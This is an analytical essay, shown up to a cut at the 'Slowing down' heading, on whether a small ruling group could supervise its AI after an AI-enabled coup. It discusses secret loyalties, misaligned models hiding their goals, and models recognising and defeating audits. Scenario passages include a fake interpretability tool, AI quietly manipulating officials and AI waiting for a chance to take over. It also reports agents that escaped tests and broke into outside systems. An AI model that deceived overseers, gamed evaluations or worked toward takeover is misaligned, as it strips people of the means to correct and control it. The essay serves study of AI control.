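# Too few trusted people to supervise AI after a small group seizes power

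## Background: seizing power with AI, and who checks AI systems today

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, or even one person, that relies on advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI systems, and that such a coup could topple an established democracy. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. The systems of April 2025, when it was written, were well short of that level.

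Most of their advice concerns prevention. If prevention fails, the ruling group (the small faction that holds power after the seizure) would govern through an AI workforce. This would be a very large number of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, doing the work that officials, soldiers, engineers and researchers used to do. Somebody would have to check that these agents do what the ruling group wants. If the group trusts almost nobody with that job, it might lose control of the AI it used to take power.

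### Why a ruler with AI needs fewer helpers

Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded. A few battalions were sometimes enough if the rest of the army stayed out, but the plotters still had to win over the soldiers in those battalions. Holding power afterwards takes far more people. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky observes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that dictators have always needed censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and clerks, any of whom may shirk, leak or conspire. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that anyone running a project that large has to persuade the staff that it is good, or at least acceptable.

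AI agents don't need to be persuaded in this way. If they can replace soldiers and officials, people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders would no longer restrain those seizing power. Forethought counts that reluctance among the crucial checks on power throughout history. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force too. The plotters could even discard their own allies once AI could do those allies' jobs. Governments already talk about large-scale automation, though so far only as a plan. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

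Gunitsky doubts that AI will let a ruler do without people entirely. He argues that engineers and data scientists must build, maintain and retrain the systems, and that the ruler cannot judge their work, so he ends up depending on a smaller and more opaque set of helpers than before. One prominent AI researcher, however, told Gunitsky that the systems would soon run themselves. If Gunitsky is right, the people a ruling group needs are roughly the people who could check its AI, so their number and loyalty matter a good deal.

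### The three risk factors

Forethought traces the danger to three features of advanced AI, and any one of them could be enough to make a coup feasible.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or group rather than to the law or an institution. It can arise without anyone planning it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. Part of the problem is that the right behaviour is hard to specify, because it is not obvious what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is.

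A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while it advances someone else's interests. Forethought worries most about a chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI agents and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation then builds the loyalty into the next, until an army buys the result. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was crude. It expected both obstacles to weaken as AI got better at deceiving and fewer humans took part in building it.

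A small group could also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs may leave only a few AI projects at the frontier, or a government may merge them into one. Inside a project, executives may cite security to cut off ordinary employees from a model's full capabilities while keeping their own access. Those who keep access can plan, hack and design weapons with tools that nobody else has, and hide how good those tools are.

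These features reinforce one another. AI agents that openly obey a chief executive are the obvious tool for planting secret loyalties, and outsiders with weaker AI may be unable to detect those loyalties. The same features also reduce the number of people who could check the AI later. A company that has replaced its engineers with AI has fewer employees who would notice a tampered model, whoever tampered with it. Forethought argues that if one project is far ahead, it may be the only one with the expertise to vet its own systems, yet its audits would be unreliable because the AI helping to run them might have the same hidden loyalty. A group that seized power this way would therefore probably have weak checks on its AI from the start.

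### An AI that obeys a bad ruler and an AI that obeys nobody

All of this assumes that the AI does what somebody wants. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes the danger of a group of people using AI to seize power over everybody else from the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves.

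The argument for taking the second danger seriously starts from the claim that some future systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, either because developers find this useful or because training happens to produce it. Money, technology and political control help with almost any goal, so such a system has a reason to acquire them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give an AI system the goals its developers want, so it might not use that power for human ends. Bales himself guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps in this argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", but the other two winners take it seriously.

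Fixing misalignment would not prevent a coup. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also went out in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. That figure is conditional on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving this century and on AI reliably doing what its controllers intend. It rests on gut estimates and a simple model, so the exact number deserves little weight. But the second condition is relevant here because it means the estimate concerns the danger to everyone else when AI does obey the ruling group.

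If its AI is misaligned, the ruling group is in danger too. One outcome Bales describes is the loss of all human influence over how civilisation develops, including that of a lone dictator. Forethought allows for a mixture of the two dangers, in which plotters who have unwittingly failed to align their AI could stage a coup with it and hold power for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves. It adds that plotters are less likely to use AI that is obviously misaligned. So if the ruling group's AI is misaligned, it will tend to be the kind that looks just like a loyal one in day-to-day work.

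People disagree about how realistic this is. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed tests and got into the systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites both as cases of systems doing what their developers never intended. They are, but they fall far short of seizing a state. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, finds such incidents serious but doubts that they are precursors of AI overthrowing governments by force, which he thinks is much harder than many people suggest. His objection seems fair where human soldiers still hold the weapons, but it is weaker where a ruling group has already handed the soldiers' work to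 AI. Steckler himself regards poorly controlled military AI as a present danger.

### What checking an AI system involves

Oversight means checking what AI systems do and why, and stopping or correcting them. It takes several forms that require different skills.

The most basic way to check an AI system is to read what it produced and its logs, the stored records of what it did and for whom. Forethought recommends reviewing logs after the fact, with knowledge of the user's official duties, because some misuse looks harmless in any one session and shows up only across many. With some systems, a reviewer can also read the chain of thought, the working text that a model generates before it answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see raw chains of thought and told it how they used and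 monitored AI internally.

Developers also test a model before they release it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the outside teams looked at long unsupervised tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. Testing the finished product has limits. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, during which a misaligned model might sabotage its successor. Tests of the model also leave out other things that matter, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use, and a model may recognise that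 it is being tested.

A deeper check, which few people can do, is to inspect a model's internals. Specialists study the numbers that make up a language model, and the activity those numbers produce, to try to work out what the model represents and what its goals are. Forethought wants this done as part of what it calls an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would get the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code with its full history of changes, because planting a secret loyalty may take unusual techniques that leave traces in the code or its history.

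According to Tom's Guide, METR investigates incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the AI's behaviour.

Findings about an AI system help little unless someone can act on them, so oversight includes the authority to stop a system. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests a hard-coded remote off-switch under human control that works however the AI behaves. It also suggests that large groups of weapons should act only with the approval of several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. A ruling group would have plenty of this authority but would have difficulty knowing when to use it.

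### Who does the checking now

The developer's own staff are the first to check an AI system. They see the training runs and the internal discussions. If the company organizes the work well, different teams control different stages of development and several people review each change to the code.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the relevant evidence is too sensitive to publish, so someone independent has to see it and report on it. The team has six members, with company laptops and office space. They can publish without Anthropic's consent, though the company can have narrow categories of information removed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level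 access*.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, on tighter terms. Depending on the task, the assessors can see some unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they aim to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Goodfire, another of the four, will analyse models during training. But only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the staff's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work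 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Governments also check AI systems. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the American and British AI safety institutes, which are public bodies with technical staff, tested its o3 model before release. Courts and regulators act after something has gone wrong. California is suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents of lost control, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. Legislatures can pass laws and call witnesses, and Apollo's chief executive has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI. Journalists put pressure on all of these institutions, and they helped make the limits on OpenAI's assessors widely known.

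A group that seized power would probably silence the press, the legislature and independent courts early, whatever its views on misalignment, because they can expose or constrain it. In two of the coups that Forethought imagines, a head of state dissolves the legislature.

Outside evaluators are even easier to remove. Companies give them access voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time. Anthropic wants evaluators who have no stake in the company and share their conclusions with the public, but a ruling group that fears betrayal would see such people as a security risk. A government institute might continue to exist, but its staff would answer to the people whose AI they were supposed to examine.

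Forethought thinks some safeguards, such as contract terms between AI companies and the government, are hard for one leader to remove because other powerful people would resist. Hadshar notes, however, that people in authority might drop safeguards that become inconvenient. After a small group has seized power, those other powerful people have already lost, so Hadshar's concern seems more applicable.

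After a small group seizes power, some or all of the AI developer's staff would remain, because somebody has to keep the systems running. Logs, monitoring software and audit tools could survive too, and the group would have reason to keep using them because it doesn't want its own AI to overthrow it. But it would lose the outsiders who can tell the remaining staff that they have missed something, and who don't fear the staff or the rulers. It would have to rely on trusted persons, people it believes are loyal who are also competent to check AI systems. A group that trusts few people may not have enough of them to know what its AI is doing.

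## The case that a small ruling group cannot supervise its AI

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argued in an online discussion of the report that people who attempt an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. They have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they can't easily have people control it at the same time, because most people oppose what the plotters want. Controlling an AI here means keeping it from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, for instance by having people review its work and block dangerous actions. A lawful government can ask any competent person to help with that, but plotters can't, because anyone who understands what their AI is doing will also discover the plot.

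Finnveden was writing about the coup attempt itself, and he drew the partly hopeful conclusion that if the AI does hand power to the plotter, it was probably aligned. But the difficulty he describes continues after the coup, because the ruling group then has a state to run and still has few people it can trust. Extended to that period, the argument has five steps, and each depends on an assumption that might be false.

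1. Supervising an AI workforce that runs a state takes many able people. This would be false if a few people could check a small sample of the work, or if software could safely do most of the checking.
2. Most people with the necessary skill oppose the ruling group, or the group believes that they do. The belief is enough, because the group decides who gets access.
3. The group drives out the critics it already employs. It will do this if it fears people more than it fears its AI, at least on the day it decides whom to dismiss.
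4. AI takes over the checking. That is dangerous if the AI reviewers make the same mistakes as the systems they review, share their goals, or can't follow what they are doing.
5. Nobody independent is left who could tell a loyal AI from one that is waiting for a better moment. For this to be a problem, a misaligned AI has to be patient enough to behave well in the meantime, and the tests that might expose it have to need people the group no longer has.

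The weakest claim seems to be that supervising AI takes many people. Finnveden gives no number, and the conclusion follows only if the group needs more checkers than it has. A large country probably contains a few hundred competent engineers who would work for almost any government, so even a ruler whom nearly everyone hates could staff a small team.

The claim about opposition is stronger, even though an engineer can loathe the ruler and still not want a misaligned AI to run the country, which gives her a reason to check it honestly. The ruler can't tell whether she is honest. If she reports that the AI is dangerous and should be switched off, she is giving the same advice a saboteur would, because the AI keeps him in power. He could fall within days if he acts on a false warning, but might notice nothing for years if he ignores a true one. So he will tend to discount the most important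 reports, even from people he has chosen to keep. Insecure rulers also generally prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, which makes this worse.

Over time, the group would have more candidates to supervise its AI than the plotters had. Some people who would never join a coup will work for a government that looks permanent, and a group in power can offer money and status or make threats. But by the time the new staff start, the AI systems may have trained their successors for months with hardly anyone watching, and the staff would have to find faults that arose before they arrived.

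### A company head with a few submissive employees

The most detailed account of how human checkers might drop out of a seizure of power is a fictional scenario from 2025, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In it, the chief executive of an invented company called OpenBrain wants to make its AI secretly loyal to himself, the danger that worries Forethought most. By July 2027, copies of a model called Agent-3 do most of the company's software research. The chief executive doesn't have the skill to plant a hidden loyalty and doesn't dare ask his engineers to commit what might be treason, so he asks a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs.

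Few people still watch the development work, and the obstacles to the chief executive's plot are mostly automated. AI monitors watch the process and report anything suspicious to people on the security and alignment teams (the alignment staff try to give AI systems the goals the company intends). The company installed these monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, and secondarily to catch AI that misbehaves. To hide his plot, the chief executive has to disable some of them, which also removes part of his own protection against misaligned AI.

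This takes very few people. He tells a few submissive employees on the two teams that he is running a secret investigation into insider threats, and they give him the access he still lacks. The story is plausible because the company recently found Chinese spies, and the teams have more or less stopped talking to each other. Copies of Agent-3 then doctor the training data and retrain OpenBrain's systems on it. No human who understands the retraining ever reviews it.

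In the story the chief executive gets what he wanted, but the AI Futures Project builds this in with two assumptions. It assumes that developers have learned to give AI the goals they intend, and that finding out an AI's actual goals is still so hard that nobody catches the plot. The project acknowledges a tension here, since people who can't tell what an AI's goals are will struggle to make sure it has the right ones. It adds that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic about the first assumption, which might well be false. The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator run from 2% to 20%, but they are conditional on AI not taking over, so they exclude the cases in which his AI turns on him.

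If the first assumption fails, the chief executive can't tell, because, as the scenario concludes, an AI that serves him and an AI that exploits him and later turns on him look "basically identical from the outside". He would have to be unreasonably confident in a loyalty he can't inspect, and the AI Futures Project hopes that this might deter people from trying. It could well deter a cautious person, but someone who already fears losing everything to the government, as this chief executive does, may find it easier to believe that the AI is on his side.

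An outside audit also fails in the story. Rival company heads suspect OpenBrain and insist that their own AI systems audit its latest model, which by then is far stronger than theirs. The model recognises the tests, changes its internals to mislead the auditors' tools and can hack their equipment, so the audit finds nothing wrong. The rivals still aren't convinced, but officials attribute their doubts to envy, and the rivals really are envious. The warning comes too late, and from people with an obvious motive to give it. A ruling group would hear most warnings about its AI from people with a similarly obvious motive.

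### The two committees in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's earlier and better-known scenario, *AI 2027*, is also set at OpenBrain and has two endings that can be compared. Both start from the same events. In May 2027 the company's contract with the Pentagon requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might leak. Losing them hardly slows the company, because AI does so much of the work. An ordinary fear of spies therefore removes some of the people most likely to raise an alarm before anyone has seized power.

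By September OpenBrain has a misaligned model, Agent-4, that hides its aims. An older model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and tools that read Agent-4's internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The alignment researchers write a memo, someone leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the public outcry leads the government to set up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee, which has ten votes, must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

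In the first ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes six to four to continue using Agent-4, largely because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. About ten experienced alignment researchers then face 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each working at 60 times human speed. Older AI systems help the researchers but can't be trusted to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good, so everything waits on human judgement. The next model, Agent-5, makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would alarm it. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case and then reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee members are delighted with Agent-5 and give it more freedom, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone.

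In the other ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. It cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies the project's expertise by five. These researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they disagree on the details and contradict one another under follow-up questions. This exposes Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down. By January, hundreds of researchers are working on a more transparent successor.

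Ten people vote in both endings, so the number of people in charge doesn't explain the difference. The second committee saves itself by letting in strangers who know the subject and disagree with one another. A group that fears betrayal would find this very hard to do. It would also lack the public pressure that a whistleblower and a newspaper put on the second committee. But if it had no serious rival abroad, it might have the advantage of being under less pressure to hurry.

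The AI Futures Project invented both votes, so neither ending is evidence that a larger team would succeed. But the endings do reflect the judgement of people who ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people while writing. The team first wrote the disaster, which seemed to them the most plausible course of events. They then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point, and the dozens of outsiders are part of their answer. They warn that this second ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and they write in a note to the story that it is very plausible nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all.

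Even the larger team benefits from its size for only a short time. By April 2028 in the more hopeful ending, nearly half a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed, and the human specialists can't keep up. The AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that they are safe. If something has gone wrong, the team won't be able to tell until it is too late. Things turn out well in the story because the humans got the earlier, more understandable models right. So if having few checkers is a handicap, it is mainly one while people can still follow what the AI does.

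*AI 2027* also describes a government much closer to the ruling group in this argument. In the AI Futures Project's hopeful ending, China's leaders suspect that their leading model is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. Their company has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had before the outsiders came. Hundreds of experts offer quick solutions, and the leadership picks one that seems right to everyone in the room. Later, American diplomats say they can prove the successor model is misaligned if they get access to it. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They do use their own older models to run tests supplied by the Americans, and the tests find nothing, but the suspect model runs security at their data centres and could have interfered. It eventually betrays them to the American AI and helps to bring down the regime. Each decision made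 sense for a government that trusted neither foreigners nor the few independent experts it might have found.

After Agent-4, the American committee grows to between ten and twenty members, half of them company executives and half officials. They distrust one another too, and some daydream about making the AI loyal to themselves. To guard against this, the committee lets every member, with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of everything any member asks the AI to do. Plotters also hesitate because they would have to deceive the alignment team, which is trying to save their lives, and because a tool that detects misaligned thoughts will also detect a hidden loyalty. Rivalry keeps more people watching the AI, and a ruling group with several strong members might keep some of that protection until one of them pushes out the rest.

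### Harari's single paranoid ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari sees a ruler's isolation as a bigger danger than a shortage of staff. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, he argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI that learned to manipulate the American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In a dictatorship, he says, the AI "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual".

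Harari argues that the main threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, who overthrew them or turned them into puppets. AI would let a ruler do without many of these subordinates. The Securitate, the secret police of communist Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height and still couldn't watch everyone all the time. A future dictator could do better with cameras, phones and software. But a ruler who gives AI that much power creates a stronger subordinate that he doesn't know how to control.

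In a passage of his book *Nexus* that Newwz Space reposted, Harari says that AI's easiest route to power is to ingratiate itself with "some paranoid Tiberius". The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and for several years left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to run affairs in Rome. Sejanus became powerful largely because Tiberius heard about the city through him. An AI that summarises a ruling group's reports, drafts its orders and reviews its other AI systems would be in a similar position.

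If Harari is right, hiring more people to check the AI won't be enough. A ruler with several hundred loyal engineers would still be easy to deceive if they all reported to him and their findings reached him through the same AI adviser. He would need people with separate sources of information and enough power to refuse him, but most dictators regard such people as enemies.

Harari's evidence for manipulation by algorithms is weaker. His main example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, where the company's algorithm, set to keep people watching, spread hateful conspiracy theories against the Rohingya minority. Internal research estimated that 53% of the videos people watched there had started playing automatically. The example shows that an algorithm can steer a mass audience in a direction nobody intended, but it is weak evidence that an AI could win over one suspicious man surrounded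 by guards, relatives and old comrades.

A ruler might be protected if he were as suspicious of his AI as of his generals. Harari accepts that an algorithmic takeover also requires the people at the top to trust the algorithm. But a ruler who refuses to trust it will need human officials and soldiers again, with all the risks that made AI attractive. In *AI 2027*, the president is used to people who flatter him and then betray him, and he rightly wonders whether the AI systems are doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that its models are thoroughly tested and obedient, and he has nobody without a stake in the answer who could check.

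Separate centres of power protect a democracy only while they remain separate. In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders all consult Agent-5, many for hours every day. It slants its advice to each of them slightly towards its own interests and arranges small favours between them. The institutions on Harari's list still exist on paper, but they no longer check the AI. His contrast between the two kinds of government therefore holds where institutions have their own sources of advice, but weakens as they come to share one. The AI Futures Project seems to accept that dispersed power offers some protection. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's latest proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

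### The ruler who wrongly believes he is in charge

Harari's puppet ruler wouldn't know that he was a puppet. Finnveden described a similar case while defending his view that a successful coup is a good sign about the AI. Another participant in the discussion had objected that such a coup might be the mixed case that Forethought's report allows for, in which a misaligned AI keeps the human plotters in place for as long as they are useful. Finnveden granted the point and asked how to classify a coup after which the AI systems are almost certain to prevail in the end, but for now keep the human leader because he is useful in international politics. The leader believes that he governs, and it isn't obvious whether humans or AI have taken over.

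Finnveden answered that it matters less than it seems whether such cases are labelled AI takeovers or human takeovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 coups appear to succeed and that in 30 of them the AI is only waiting to take over. Counting those 30 as AI takeovers leaves 70 rulers who are fairly safe from their AI, while counting all 100 as human takeovers means that almost a third later become AI takeovers. Either way, 30 of the 100 rulers lose everything, and all 100 feel equally secure right after the coup.

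An AI that plans to seize power might have several reasons to wait. In the AI Futures Project's disastrous ending, Agent-5 could plausibly seize power by the end of 2027, but people could still switch it off, and they still control most of the world's physical power, including nuclear weapons. Waiting lowers its risk of failure and loses it almost nothing, so it works within the existing government and breaks rules only when it is very sure that nobody will notice. People trust it more with every week that passes without incident. A ruler can therefore learn very little from an AI's long record of good service, since an AI with these plans would take care to produce one.

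Finnveden's example assumes that the AI is nearly certain to win. If that is already true on the day of the coup, the number of trusted people the ruler has afterwards makes no difference. A shortage of checkers increases the danger only if the AI is waiting to act and people could still stop it. It is difficult for an AI in that position to keep a false story consistent across a great many copies and probably over several generations of models. The frozen copies of Agent-4 failed to do this when researchers questioned them separately. A ruling group could try the same test with a handful of specialists, if the specialists knew enough to ask awkward follow-up questions and the ruler believed them when they reported that the answers didn't match.

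## The case that a few trusted people are enough

Nobody seems to have made the full case that a few trusted people could supervise AI after a coup. People who write about AI-enabled coups mostly want to prevent them, so they have little reason to work out how a ruling group could keep its AI under control. But several of them have made points that together suggest a handful of loyal and competent people might be enough. Alignment may already work by the time of the coup. AI can do much of the checking, and a ruler can pay or force experts he distrusts to do the rest. Once he has no rivals at home, he can slow down. Free countries don't have enough people to check AI either, so a ruling group may not be much worse off.

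These replies are less independent than they look, because the ones about AI reviewers and slowing down work much better if the AI systems are already well aligned.

### Solving alignment before the seizure

If developers have already learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, the ruling group has much less to check. Its few trusted people would look for accidents and tampering, which is far easier than catching AI systems that hide their aims. Discussions of AI-enabled coups often start from this position. When Davidson appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host proposed that they assume alignment was largely solved, at least for practical purposes. This was a simplification, and it might not hold for real plotters.

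Tom Davidson pointed out on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, August 2025) that a coup can succeed even if the plotter is wrong about his AI's loyalty. So the ruling group's belief that its AI is aligned has to be true, and the group needs some way of knowing that it is.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that plotters could be confident enough in their AI to use it to seize power. A company head who has built a secret loyalty into the company's AI knows that an AI can hide its goals from everyone who tests it. Filan thought such a person should worry that the AI is hiding goals from him too. If he uses it to take power, the AI might keep the power for itself.

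Davidson wasn't convinced, because an AI that can deceive its makers may have no inclination to. The company might have good evidence of this, for instance if specialists examined the model's internals throughout training. He also argued that an AI's secret loyalty doesn't have to mean it could deceive its makers. It can easily pass the outside auditors' tests because the company has trained it to. The company could keep much more sophisticated tests for its own use, which the AI has never practised on and isn't clever enough to cheat on.

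He also expects that people will be able to build secret loyalties into AI systems before those systems can hide goals on their own. A company could have a million very capable AI systems work out how to hide a loyalty and train the new model accordingly. A model that developed its own goals by accident would have to work out how to hide them alone and get it right the first time. If Davidson is right about the order, there may be a period when AI can seize a country for somebody but can't yet fool the people who made it. A group that took power during that period would start with AI it could trust, and a few people with good tests might be able to confirm this.

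Filan next questioned whether a sane company head would accept the risk. Even if the head were 95% sure the AI had no hidden goals, a one in 20 chance of bringing on an AI takeover would be a bad bet for someone with a lot to lose, and the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives. Davidson answered that the company might well have released the same model commercially at that level of risk, or at 0.5%, and that he didn't see why teaching it loyalty to the head would make it more likely to be misaligned. Filan replied that the plotter also plans to spread the AI more widely and give it more power than the company otherwise would.

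Davidson said this was a good point that he hadn't thought of. Plotters probably would deploy their AI faster than their competitors, because a coup is much harder if another company's AI controls half the army. Anyone already worried about misalignment would then have a reason to hold back. But he expects AI companies to deploy their systems everywhere anyway, because they won't be very worried. Filan agreed that a plotter who deploys only 20% more than he otherwise would isn't adding much risk.

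The concession helps a ruling group less than it may seem to. If worry about misalignment deters some people from attempting a coup, those who go ahead will tend to be those who worry least. Some of them will be right not to worry, but people who don't worry are also less likely to have run the strong internal tests that Davidson's answer relies on.

Those tests also have to be kept from the people or AI systems that train the AI. Davidson explained on AXRP that the staff who plant a secret loyalty would want help from the staff who look for hidden goals, or at least access to their code, so they could train the AI to pass. A plotter who did this with all of the company's tests could no longer rely on them to protect himself. He would have to hold some back, and if AI systems did the retraining, he would have to hide those tests from them too.

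Even then, he would have tested only one model. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he thinks it might be very hard for the company's main model to make sure that one small group controls all of it. If that is hard for a very capable AI, the group's few specialists will struggle to check the result. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the chance of an AI takeover at roughly the same, though he calls the coup figure "very made up". Given these estimates, he clearly doesn't assume that alignment will be solved in time.

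### Using AI as reviewer and adviser

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the computers used to train a very capable model could run hundreds of millions of copies of it, so a leader who secretly diverted 1% of them would have the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people plotting for him. A ruling group could instead use those copies to check the rest of the AI workforce. Its human staff would then deal only with what those copies flagged, and a small team might keep up.

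AI systems can stand in for human reviewers if they don't share the faults of the systems they review. Davidson suggested on AXRP that two companies could train their AI separately and have each company's systems audit the other's. One system might control a robot while the other could shut it down. If one had a hidden loyalty, that would not be strong evidence that the other shared it or would collude. Davidson proposed this as a way to prevent coups, but a ruling group could use it to protect itself. A head of state who had taken control of several AI companies could do this more easily than a chief executive who controlled only one. But they would have to keep at least two of the companies separate, with different staff and training methods, and a nervous ruler would be tempted to merge them. How far such an arrangement could replace people depends on how often separately trained systems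 make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

Davidson's conversation with 80,000 Hours also suggests how a few people might divide the work. In the worst arrangement he described, every AI system answers to one person. He thought it much better to automate each team separately, with people overseeing each team and barriers between teams. A ruler with a dozen trusted people could put each in charge of one area, so that a faulty system in the tax office could not easily reach the army. The ruler would have to accept that each of the dozen knew more about one area than he did.

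The ruler can also ask AI for advice, including advice about AI. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson expects an AI that took over to be more competent than a human who did at some very difficult problems, such as handling threats, but he grants that a human who followed AI advice could handle them equally well. If so, it matters less that the ruler and his circle don't understand AI. The ruler could describe his plans for running the country and ask whether he would still be in charge in ten years. He has a selfish reason to ask, and an honest AI adviser could tell him a lot.

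But he needs an honest adviser, and he can't find out whether it is honest by asking it. He might do better with an older, weaker model that his people understand, as OpenBrain did when an older system found the first evidence against Agent-4. He would also have to follow advice he disliked. An honest adviser might tell him to bring back the critics he had dismissed, or to give several people the power to switch the system off, and a suspicious man could take either recommendation as proof that someone had tampered with it. In the online discussion of Forethought's report, Davidson predicted that people attempting a takeover would carry out plans from their AI advisers that they didn't fully understand and nobody independent had checked. He listed this as one of the ways a coup would massively increase the risk from misaligned AI.

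### Paying, coercing and watching the experts

A ruler can use experts without trusting them. On AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups mainly by what soldiers expect. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. Once the army seems united, other people have little to gain from resisting and are better off working within the new order. This presumably goes for most AI engineers too. Many who would have fought the coup beforehand will want to keep their jobs and protect their families afterwards.

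Davidson also mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one, because it couldn't run the country without other people's cooperation. Powerful AI would weaken that constraint. A ruler who still needed humans to check his AI would depend on perhaps a few hundred specialists, and he could pay them extravagantly, threaten them and keep them under guard much more easily than he could a whole society. Governments have put distrusted scientists to work under guard before.

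The ruler would still have trouble telling an honest warning from sabotage. He could have two teams examine the same system separately and reward only the faults that both could demonstrate. But he would need enough specialists for two teams and someone who could judge disagreements between them.

The ruler would also need someone to watch the experts. The easiest way is to have AI read their messages and report on their loyalty, but if he uses the AI workforce for this, it will be monitoring the people who are supposed to check it. A misaligned AI could accuse the engineer who was about to expose it, and the ruler, who already half suspects her, would probably believe the accusation. So he needs human guards, or AI that is independent of the systems being checked.

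Coercion probably works better for some kinds of work than others. A ruler can make an engineer run every test on a list and check that she has done it. It is much harder to make her think of a test that isn't on the list, or spend three weeks investigating a small oddity when she could report that everything is fine. If the AI isn't hiding anything, running the listed tests may be enough.

### Slowing down

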